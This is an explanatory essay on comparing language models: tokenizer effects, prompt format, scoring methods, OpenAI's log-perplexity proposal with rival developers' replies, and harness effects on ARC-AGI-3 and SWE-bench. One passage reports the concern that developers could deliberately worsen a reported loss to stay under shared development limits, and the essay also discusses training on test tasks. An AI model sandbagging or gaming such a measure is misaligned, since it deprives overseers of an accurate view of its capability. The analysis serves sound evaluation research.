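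A tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the left splits the prompt "1337 + 985 =" into 133 | 7 | + | 985 | =, leaving out the spaces, while one that separates every digit produces 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | + | 9 | 8 | 5 | =. The tokenizer replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary, which the model uses to look up a vector, a list of learned values that represents the token. The vector for "133" doesn't spell out its digits, so the model must have learned them in training. The token "133" here means 133 tens, while "985" means 985 ones, so the two don't line up for addition. Both models write the answer, 2322, one token at a time, so the first has to produce "232" in a single step, while the second can start with "2".

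Tokens that contain several letters cause a similar problem. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, generated random strings of two letters and asked commercial models how often one of the letters occurred. They used 1,000 strings in each of three length ranges and told the models to write down a running count. Because they couldn't change the tokenizers, they varied the format of the strings. Checks on open tokenizers suggested that each token in a plain string contains two to four letters. Spaces or commas separate the letters, but the separator often shares a token with a letter. Adding quotation marks gives each letter its own token. The table shows the percentage of correct counts for the letter a.

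| How the letters were written | GPT-4o mini, 10–20 letters | GPT-4o mini, 30–40 letters | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10–20 letters | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 30–40 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abaab | 45.7 | 2.0 | 86.3 | 50.6 |
| a b a a b | 58.4 | 10.9 | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| a, b, a, a, b | 55.4 | 28.1 | 94.9 | 91.4 |
| "a", "b", "a", "a", "b" | 96.8 | 56.1 | 93.0 | 87.3 |

On the shorter strings, Claude led by about 41 points when the letters ran together, but GPT-4o mini led by about 4 when each letter was in quotation marks. On the longest plain strings, every error GPT-4o mini made in counting the letter a was an undercount, as one would expect if it missed letters inside tokens. But the punctuation also makes the string longer, so the method doesn't perfectly isolate the tokenizer's effect. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this extra length is why Claude did slightly worse with quotation marks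 than with commas.

Those models date from 2024, but more recent ones still have the problem. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) asked eight open-weight models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, to count the characters in English words. With reasoning off and no worked examples, accuracy fell from 97.7% on words that formed a single token to 46.2% on words of six or more tokens. With reasoning on, it fell from 100% to 75%. Some of this drop is due to word length, since longer words take more tokens. A better test compares words with random strings of the same length, which tokenizers split into shorter pieces, averaging about 1.9 characters per token instead of 3.2. Across several tasks, the random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 comparisons that showed a significant difference. Another 172 comparisons showed none, so the effect is real but far from universal.

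*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) also found that models count letters less accurately in words that split into more tokens. But more tokens don't always mean more errors. When *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) tested how well models count items in a list, every model did better on random strings, even though each item took about four times as many tokens. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a model could in principle learn how many of each letter every token contains and add them up, so tokenization doesn't make letter counting impossible, and a model that fails may have other weaknesses. Larni and colleagues tested no closed models, so their results don't show how far the leading commercial systems have overcome the problem.

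### Models that differ only in their tokenizers

Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models to test whether tokenizers affect more than tasks like counting letters, which few customers need. The models had the same architecture, data sources and starting values, and differed only in their tokenizers. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) evaluated these models on standard benchmarks in five languages. The best and worst average scores differed by 3.4 to 8.0 points, depending on the language. On one benchmark, scores ranged from 36% to 82%.

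The tokenizers also affected how well the models coped with messy text. Altıntaş and colleagues altered simple questions with typing errors, missing accents and other small changes. Accuracy fell by 17% on average with the most robust tokenizer and by 27% with the least robust. Writing the text in decorative Unicode characters reduced accuracy by 53% on average, but by only 11% with the tokenizer from the XGLM model. That tokenizer first converts decorative characters to plain ones, so the model using it received an easier prompt than the others did.

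These experiments don't completely isolate the tokenizer. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, but token length varies by tokenizer, so one model trained on about 100 gigabytes of text and another on 471. The models also ranged from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters because their vocabularies differed in size. A larger model may score differently, although robustness barely changed between versions with 300 million and 7 billion parameters.

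An evaluator who knew two models' tokenizers still couldn't calculate how much to adjust the models' scores to account for them. Lopardo and colleagues compared 27 existing measures of tokenizers, such as how much they compress text, with the performance of 159 models, and none predicted performance reliably across languages, tasks and groups of models. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that tokenizers also shift prediction loss, which makes loss harder to use as a common measure.

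### Prompt format

The layout of a prompt can matter as much as its content. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites early results in which subtle formatting changes could raise or lower the score of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 points. For GPT-3.5, the largest spread was 56 points, but the median across 53 tasks was 6.4, which is a better guide to an ordinary comparison. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 was still sensitive to format, but less so than GPT-3.5.

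Later work shows the problem has persisted. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that replacing only the separator between worked examples can change accuracy by 30 points. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four models on seven tasks with five ways of specifying the answer format, using 140,000 responses in total. Some models were much more sensitive than others, largely because the marking software couldn't read some of their answers. Larni and colleagues had this problem with a model that put its answers in bold, and they had to adapt their software to avoid recording correct answers as errors.

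Adding one worked example to a prompt can change whether a model scores higher with reasoning on or off. When Larni and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-27B whether strings were palindromes, it scored 95.5% with reasoning on and 91.9% with it off. With one example added, it scored 81.9% with reasoning on and 89.9% with it off.

An evaluator can look for a favourable format by asking the model to choose one. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) asked each of several models that accept images to choose from a list of formats for multiple-choice questions. All but one chose similar formats, and the chosen formats did better than random choices, though they were not always the best on the list. This method needs only ordinary access, so it could also work with closed models.

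### Reading probabilities or marking written answers

An evaluator can compare the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers, as in the cloze format, instead of marking what it writes. This removes many auxiliary task demands. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) tested whether removing these demands helps small models more than large ones. The paper distinguishes demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, while presenting the same sum as a story adds demands unrelated to arithmetic.

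They used 13 open base models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and compared a more demanding method with a less demanding one on four tasks:

- **Number patterns.** The model either wrote the missing digits or "chose" among possible answers by probability.
- **Trick questions.** The two methods were the same as for number patterns. One question says that a chair and a coat cost $13 together and that the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 is tempting.
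- **Predicting the last word of a passage.** The researchers read the word's probability either directly after the passage or after a prompt asking which word was most likely to come next.
- **Grammar.** They either compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect sentence or asked the model which was more grammatical.

For each model they measured the "demand gap", the difference in performance between the two methods. For three of the tasks they expressed accuracy p as log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so that gaps between accuracies near 0% or 100% wouldn't look artificially small. For word prediction they compared log probabilities. The gap tended to shrink as models got larger, and this trend was statistically significant on every task except the trick questions, where larger models more often favoured the tempting answer. Pythia, one of the five model families, was an exception on several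 tasks. They also tested one model on number patterns and word prediction at ten points during its training, and the less demanding method revealed both abilities earlier.

Suppose a small model scores 70% when the evaluator reads its probabilities and 40% when it has to write its answers, while a large model scores 90% and 85%. Switching to written answers increases the large model's apparent lead from 20 points to 45, though the larger figure may be the relevant one for customers who need written answers.

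The demand gap is probably smaller in current commercial models than in the base models Hu and Frank used, because post-training gives a model practice at following instructions. The gap may still matter, since the newer models in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues outperformed older ones on ARC Challenge only when the questions had lettered options. Hu and Frank couldn't test closed models because their method requires token probabilities, but an outsider can still vary the written format. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026), for example, compares multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended versions of the same questions.

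The tokenizer still affects comparisons based on probabilities. A longer answer usually has a lower total probability, because that total is the product of more token probabilities. Hu and Frank corrected for this on the trick questions by averaging over tokens, but two tokenizers may split the same answer into different numbers of tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues instead divided by the answer's length in bytes, which is the same for every model.

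### Long documents and images

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once, so how much text fits depends on the tokenizer as well as the architecture. In TokSuite's training data, a token covered about 1 byte of text with the byte-level tokenizer and about 4.7 bytes with Gemma-2's, so a 4,096-token window would hold about 4 kilobytes of text with the first and 19 with the second. If a document is too long, the software serving a closed model may drop or condense part of it without telling the user, and the model may fail because the relevant passage is missing. The effect of prompt format may also differ in long documents. *Prompt Design at Scale* notes that two of the main studies of format, including the one that found the 76-point swings, did not vary context length.

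Systems also differ in how they prepare images. Some shrink a picture to a set size before the model processes it, while others cut it into tiles. If a chart is 2,000 pixels wide with labels 12 pixels high, shrinking it to a width of 500 pixels leaves the labels 3 pixels high and illegible. Cutting it into full-resolution tiles keeps the labels readable, but the model has to follow a line from one tile to the next. The same file therefore tests fine vision in one system and the ability to join pieces in the other. It is unclear how much this affects published rankings.

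An evaluator who knew the architecture could control some of these conditions. Without that knowledge, she can only vary the input and see whether the score changes.

| Condition | What she could hold fixed if she knew the architecture | What she can test from outside | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | How finely the tokenizers cut the questions, by choosing questions they cut alike | Adding spaces or commas between letters or digits | How much of the remaining gap comes from the tokenizer |
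| Prompt format | A match between each prompt and the layout used in post-training | Several layouts, with the spread of scores | Whether an untried layout would do better |
| Scoring method | Probability scoring per byte for every model, given access to the probabilities | Matched multiple-choice and open-ended questions | How probable the correct answer was when the model wrote another |
| Context length | Document lengths that fit the smallest window | Moving the key passage and adding irrelevant text | Whether the serving software removed anything |
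| Images | Image sizes that no system alters | Enlarging the labels or cropping the picture | Whether the model failed to see or failed to reason |

### How much hidden technique matters

Developers also keep private their data recipes and training methods, which may give one company an advantage over another with the same resources. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried to measure that advantage. They collected data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted this equation:

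ln(y/(1 − y)) = β<sub>0</sub> + β log<sub>10</sub> C + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score after a correction for guessing, and C is its training compute. δ depends on which of three periods the model came out in, ν depends on its developer, and ε is the remainder, which the study treats as specific to the model. The estimate of β was 0.79. Ten times as much compute therefore multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%.

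The equation can convert a developer's advantage into an equivalent amount of compute. Microsoft's ν was 1.41, and 10<sup>1.41/0.79</sup> is about 60, so its models scored as if they had used 60 times as much compute as models from small developers. For DeepSeek, the multiple was only 2.3. Efficiency also varied within companies. After adjusting for developer and release period, a major developer's model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

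Mertens and colleagues report that training compute explains 80–90% of performance differences among frontier (highest-scoring) models. They took the best model from the first and last periods, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, and divided each one's score among the terms of their equation. Compute's share was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. Compute also grew about 5,000-fold between the two, enough to account for the whole improvement. This helps explain how frontier models became so good, but it doesn't show that compute causes 88% of the difference between two rival models released in the same month. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, compute, release period and developer together explained only 61% of the variation in scores. Across all 809 models, compute alone explained 32%.

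Like Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the researchers estimated compute from the numbers of parameters and training tokens. They could usually find these figures in developers' documents for open models. For 16 models, mainly large proprietary ones, they relied on outside estimates from LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. When they left those models out, compute was still the largest contributor to progress at the frontier, but its contribution in log odds fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The best recent model in that analysis was DeepSeek V3, an open model, so the check provides little evidence about closed models at the frontier.

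The study's estimates are also too imprecise to reveal much about the closed developers that people most want to compare. In the full sample, the advantages of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI over small developers were not statistically significant. OpenAI's estimated advantage is equivalent to about ten times the compute. A rough 95% interval based on the published standard error runs from a fifth to more than 500 times, so OpenAI could have a very large technical advantage or none.

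Even a precise estimate of a developer's advantage could partly reflect preparation for the test. Anything that raises MMLU-Pro scores at a given level of compute counts as efficiency in the equation, including contamination and training on the test task. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared technical progress made models 7.5 times as efficient over the period, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that most of newer models' apparent advantage per unit of compute disappeared once older and newer models had equal practice on the test task. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on a mathematics benchmark, developer effects were somewhat larger, and they suggest that some companies may have targeted mathematics.

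They also excluded ten reasoning models because they had no data on how much compute these models use while answering. With those models included, progress at the frontier appeared less dependent on training compute, though training compute remained the largest factor. Many of today's leading models reason before they answer, so the published estimates may not apply to them. An evaluator with reliable compute figures for two closed models could still roughly predict which would score higher. If the result surprised her, she wouldn't know whether the higher-scoring model was built with better techniques, trained more for the test, or given a prompt that happened to suit it.

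## Perplexity as a common measure across developers

Some of these problems disappear if evaluators test a model before post-training, and only on how well it predicts text. This test needs no instructions, answer format or marking software, so no prompt can suit one model better than another. Developers have long measured prediction internally, but they rarely publish the results. OpenAI published some of its results on 22 November 2026, in an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He proposed that developers use the measure, log-perplexity, to compare their models and to set common limits on development. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), a news report, says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the proposal.

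### How the measure works

At each point in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To measure log-perplexity, an evaluator feeds the model a text of N tokens, x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>N</sub>, and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity L is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities:

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(x<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>i−1</sub>)

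Suppose the model gave the three tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the average, L, is about 0.77. Perplexity is e<sup>L</sup>, here about 2.2, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. Lower values of both L and perplexity are better. Researchers also call L the cross-entropy loss, or the pretraining loss when they measure it on a base model. The text must be "held out", meaning the developer kept it out of the training data.

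Predicting text is equivalent to compressing it. A compression program that uses a language model's predictions needs about −log<sub>2</sub> p bits to store a token to which the model assigns probability p, so a token with probability 1/4 takes two bits and one the model was almost sure of takes close to none. Pachocki therefore describes pretraining as building a compressor. In his view, most of a model's intelligence comes from this stage, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning draw out abilities the compressor already has.

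### OpenAI's figures and their weaknesses

OpenAI measured its models on what Hindustan Times describes as a fixed, held-out snapshot of the company's own code. Log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. It was about 0.76 for a recent model that, according to Pachocki, began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these values correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

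The figures cover 13 models, and most of the improvement is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) worked with Tom Cunningham, their colleague at the evaluation organisation METR, to fit two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in small part to AI systems doing some of the research.

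Some of that acceleration may come from how OpenAI took the measurements. Zvi Mowshowitz reports on his blog, thezvi, that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned about this. Mowshowitz doubts it, but he notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. He also says the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 3% longer on this code, an equally good model would have scored about 0.94 per token instead of 0.91. An uncorrected change would hide some of the earlier progress and make the later acceleration look sharper. The tokenizer change couldn't have caused the fall in 2026, because GPT-4o came out in 2024.

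Pachocki lists four weaknesses of the measure:

- Developers use different test sets and different mixtures of training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Log-perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses advances outside pretraining, most notably chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.
- Nobody knows the lowest score that is possible. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss.

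The unknown floor makes it hard to say how far apart two models are. Suppose one model scores 0.76 and another 0.70. If the floor is 0.40, the second model has a sixth less avoidable loss than the first, but if the floor is 0.64, it has half as much. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares prediction loss to reaction time, which is related to human intelligence but not linearly. A regulator could use the score to rank models, but shouldn't assume that a gap of 0.06 always means the same thing.

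Several people who commented on the proposal were troubled that the score isn't connected to any particular task. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki agrees that this wasn't clear in advance. He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. According to PYMNTS, a financial news site, Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score does not prove accuracy. They are right, because a good predictor of human writing has to predict common mistakes as well as facts. If most people who write about a battle get its date wrong, a model that gives the wrong date a high probability will have a lower loss than one that favors the correct date.

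Benchmarks often can't compare models of very different ability, a problem that log-perplexity mostly avoids. Pachocki notes that it would make little sense to give GPT-2 or GPT-3 most modern tests, and that the tests of their day were largely saturated by around GPT-4. An evaluator can compute log-perplexity for every model in the series on the same text. He concedes that the choice of text still matters, because code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. He chose OpenAI's code because the company currently relies most on log-perplexity on that code.

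### From tokens to bytes

Log-perplexity is an average per token, and developers cut text into tokens differently. A tokenizer that cuts text into smaller pieces gives the model more predictions, many of them easy. After "straw", for example, the token "berry" may be almost certain. These easy predictions lower the average without making the model better at predicting the text as a whole.

Comparing perplexity per token could favour or penalise particular companies. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observed that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Without an adjustment for this, Anthropic's models would look better, and closer to any shared limit, than they are. Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, quickly replied that the company wasn't making a specific proposal and that the adjustment wasn't hard.

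The arithmetic is indeed easy. If a text has N tokens, the model's total loss on it is N·L in natural-log units. Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits. If each token covers b bytes on average, the text is N·b bytes long, so

bits per byte = N·L / (ln 2 · N·b) = L / (b · ln 2)

The number of tokens cancels out. The value of b has to come from the test text, because a tokenizer that produces long tokens on English prose may produce short ones on code.

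Suppose that Model A has a log-perplexity of 0.82 and that its tokens average 4.0 bytes, while Model B scores 0.90 with tokens of 4.6 bytes. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity per token | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Bytes per token | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Bits per byte | 0.296 | 0.282 |
| Compressed size of a 1,000-kilobyte file | 37.0 kB | 35.3 kB |

Model B has lower perplexity per byte, even though model A has lower perplexity per token. The per-byte comparison is the right one because both models must encode the same file, and B compresses it to a smaller size.

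### Microsoft's comparison

Microsoft could skip this conversion because it uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI, so b is the same for both companies' models and dividing by it can't change their order. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, responded to Pachocki's essay by announcing that Microsoft's base model, MAI-2 Base, had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, which Microsoft used with OpenAI's permission. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Suleyman says this is in the same ballpark as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

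The comparison shows that perplexity has the advantage of not requiring a finished product. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reported in October that Microsoft had pretrained the model, which the article calls MAI-Base-2, on 16,000 Nvidia processors for 38 days and was still working on its post-training.

Suleyman calls Microsoft's access to the test set "a special case". Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI and, according to Exame, holds a licence to its models and products until 2032. OpenAI is unlikely to give other rivals its private code. Suleyman says comparisons between other companies may have to use bits per byte and will need different test sets.

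Even with the same test set and tokenizer, the comparison may favor OpenAI's model. The test consists of OpenAI's code, and OpenAI's training data may contain more code with the same naming habits and internal tools than Microsoft's does. If so, the 0.819 figure would make Microsoft's model look worse than it would on text equally unfamiliar to both models.

### What bits per byte leaves uncorrected

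A model is best at predicting the kinds of text it saw most in training, so the choice of test can decide the ranking. Suppose Model A scores 0.30 bits per byte on code and 0.80 on prose, while Model B scores 0.33 on code and 0.75 on prose. A ranks first only if code makes up more than 62.5% of the test. Either ranking is correct for its test, but a single score doesn't show what mix of text produced it.

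In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2026) included the pretraining loss of the company's models from Claude 1 onwards. But as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare only the shapes of the two curves. Even the shapes need careful interpretation, because a developer that shifts its training towards code will see its loss on code fall faster, whether or not its models are getting better at other things.

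Mowshowitz argues that this is acceptable at first, because the change in score within one developer's models matters most. That is reasonable for judging whether progress is speeding up, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which of two companies has the stronger model.

Leakage distorts prediction loss even more than test scores. A model that has memorised a passage predicts it almost perfectly, so its loss there is close to zero. If a model's true log-perplexity is 0.80 and it has memorised 5% of the test tokens, its measured score will be about 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. The 0.04 difference is half the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. A company's private code is less likely to have leaked into training data than a public benchmark, but programmers copy code between projects and companies release some of it. If AI models wrote part of the test code, later models from the same developer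 may also predict it unusually well.

The amount of preceding text also affects the loss. A model can predict the end of a file better if it is given the beginning, and better still if it is also given related files. Two evaluators who use the same model and test set will therefore get different losses if one gives the model each file separately and the other gives it a whole project.

Developers could also manipulate the score deliberately. A company that wants to top a ranking has a reason to lower its loss by training on text like the test, but if regulators or rivals use the score as a limit, the company has a reason to raise its loss. Kaplan is concerned about the second case. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) summarises his argument that changes to the training method could worsen the reported loss at almost no cost and without weakening the model. Zach Stein-Perlman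 made the same objection in a comment on Manheim's post. Manheim replied that pretraining perplexity is harder to manipulate than most of the plausible alternatives, but he agreed that a developer could easily sabotage its own score on a known dataset.

### Ability added after pretraining

Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, another Chinese report, gives the numbers he used. He compared OpenAI's published losses with each model's score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one figure.

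| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity of base model | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also barely differ in loss, while their index scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 is only slightly better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Based on this, Mowshowitz thinks nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

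Because the index consists of benchmarks, some of the gain may come from training models on the kinds of tasks they test. This probably doesn't explain all of the gain, since reasoning models can do long pieces of mathematics and programming that earlier models couldn't.

Pachocki could answer that the base models under GPT-4o and o1 had the same latent abilities and that reinforcement learning merely brought out more of them in o1. On that view, log-perplexity is closer to a measure of competence, and the capability index reflects performance after different amounts of elicitation. GPT-4.5 would then have had more potential than o3, though nobody fully drew it out. Kaplan's figures can't rule this out. But the answer is useful only for forecasting what a developer could build from a base model. A customer who used loss to choose between o3 and GPT-4.5 would have picked the weaker product,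 and a regulator who used it to set priorities would have put the wrong model first.

Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He wants developers to track it alongside tests of the finished model. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity "a natural metric to track" and hoped that other companies would publish theirs. A colleague who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, was unsure that it was the right measure for pacing development but thought it much better than training compute alone, because much of the recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. Unlike a count of operations, log-perplexity reflects those gains when they occur in pretraining.

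### What developers would have to run and reveal

A comparison open to other companies would start with a new test text that no developer owns. The text should cover several kinds of writing, such as code, scientific papers, fiction and legal documents, with a separate score for each so that readers can see whether a model's lead depends on the mix of writing. It should also be newer than the training data of every model compared, and someone would have to keep it secret until the test.

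Each developer would then have to run its base model on this text or let an evaluator do so. Outsiders can't run the test through the public service, which normally offers only the post-trained model, because post-training changes the probabilities that the measure depends on. The test would take little compute, since the model only has to process the text once without generating any answers, and ten megabytes at four bytes per token is 2.5 million tokens.

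Developers could keep their tokenizers private by reporting the total number of bits for each document, which the evaluator could then divide by the document's length in bytes. Results for each document would also let her estimate how much of a small gap between models is due to chance. She would have to tell every developer where each document begins and ends and how much earlier text the model may use. Each developer would also have to search its training data for the test documents and report any overlap.

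The companies would also need to agree on what counts as a base model. Pachocki acknowledges that new training methods can blur the line between training phases. If one company measured its model before adding example instructions and responses to the pretraining data, and another measured afterwards, their scores would come from different stages of development.

Some of the remaining obstacles are commercial and legal. OpenAI hesitated to publish its figures because competitors could see from them where it stands. Anthropic had recently listed its shares, and Mowshowitz had warned that securities law might make it hard for the company to publish its own figures before 14 December, but Kaplan's reply came out ten days earlier. Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Anthropic had withheld this kind of figure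 from the Transparency Index a year before.

Finally, each developer would have to say which of its products came from which base model. Without that, a customer looking at a score of 0.904 wouldn't know whether it belonged to GPT-4o, o1 or both.

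## Reasoning budgets, tools and test harnesses

Prediction loss is a poor guide to how well a model handles a long task, such as repairing a program or learning a game. To measure that, evaluators run the model as an agent, which takes an action, receives the result and chooses its next action. A language model can only turn text into more text, so it needs a harness to carry out its actions and feed back the results. Changing the harness can change the score as much as changing the model. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games with one harness and 99.9% with another.

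### One game from first prompt to final score

The games belong to ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems learn unfamiliar tasks. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, with up to 16 colours and at least six levels each. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. One game runs like this:

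1. The evaluator sets the model's name, reasoning level and token limit. The harness then sends a first prompt through an API, the interface that lets outside software use the model.
2. The prompt contains the current grid as text. The model may reason privately before it replies.
3. The harness looks for an action in the reply. According to ARC Prize's documentation, it accepts either ordinary text containing the name of an available action or a structured reply containing exactly one action.
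4. The harness makes the move in the game and collects the new grid.
5. The harness assembles the next prompt, including some or all of the earlier play and perhaps the model's earlier reasoning.
6. The cycle repeats until the model finishes the last level or reaches a limit on actions, tokens or money.
7. The scoring software compares the model's number of actions on each level with a human baseline.

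Nearly every step of an evaluation involves a choice that can favour one model. Many providers imitate an older OpenAI interface, which lets evaluators run many models with the same code, but some models do worse through it. Epoch AI cites MiniMax, a developer that reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the common one on tau-bench, a test with simulated users. Strict rules for reading replies favour models that follow formats reliably. Letting models see only a short history favours those that write good notes, and a tight limit on actions hurts models that learn by experimenting.

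The scoring rule also affects which models do well. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula used at launch. For each level, the software divides the human's number of actions by the model's, squares the result and caps it at 1. A model that needs 20 actions where the human needs 10 therefore gets 25% for that level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for an hour between moves without lowering its score. This favours models that think a lot and act little.

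In programming tests, the harness also gives the model tools, such as a file editor, and a working copy of the software it must repair. Epoch AI found that switching harnesses changed results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* treats these figures as percentage points and reports that the scores in Epoch's chart ranged from about 55% to 72%. The best published score on this test rose by only 6 points in the six months to early 2026, so changing the harness can affect a score more than half a year of apparent progress. Epoch also found that the effect is larger for weaker models, so a poor harness can exaggerate the gap between a weak model and a strong one.

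The prompt matters much less on simple tests. Epoch tried several prompts and sampling settings with one of OpenAI's open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions. Scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could easily be chance on so few questions. The company hosting an open model had a far larger effect. The Decoder reports that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on the same test through some hosts and below 40% through others. Some hosts refused requests or cut replies short, and Epoch counted these errors as wrong answers to show how much a bad host can lower a model's score.

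### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The argument over ARC-AGI-3's harness began in July 2026 with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored only 7.8% although it had already beaten a full-length Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness's limits on the model's memory. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves with some brief notes, but the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again on every turn, with less and less of its history.

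OpenAI wrote a harness that retained the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises the older part of a conversation instead of deleting it. On the 25 public games, Sol scored 38.3% with this harness, up from 13.3%, and used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI argues that its harness is the better test because the company trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming product.

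ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet largely accepted this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to every API user. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if evaluators report the settings and the cost. The Decoder also describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had accessed Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If so, the supposedly neutral harness favoured Anthropic.

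ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it describes the Standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every provider, in which the model chooses what to write down and carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the provider designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long conversations. The table gives the results on the "semi-private" games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to the developers' servers during a test.

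| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

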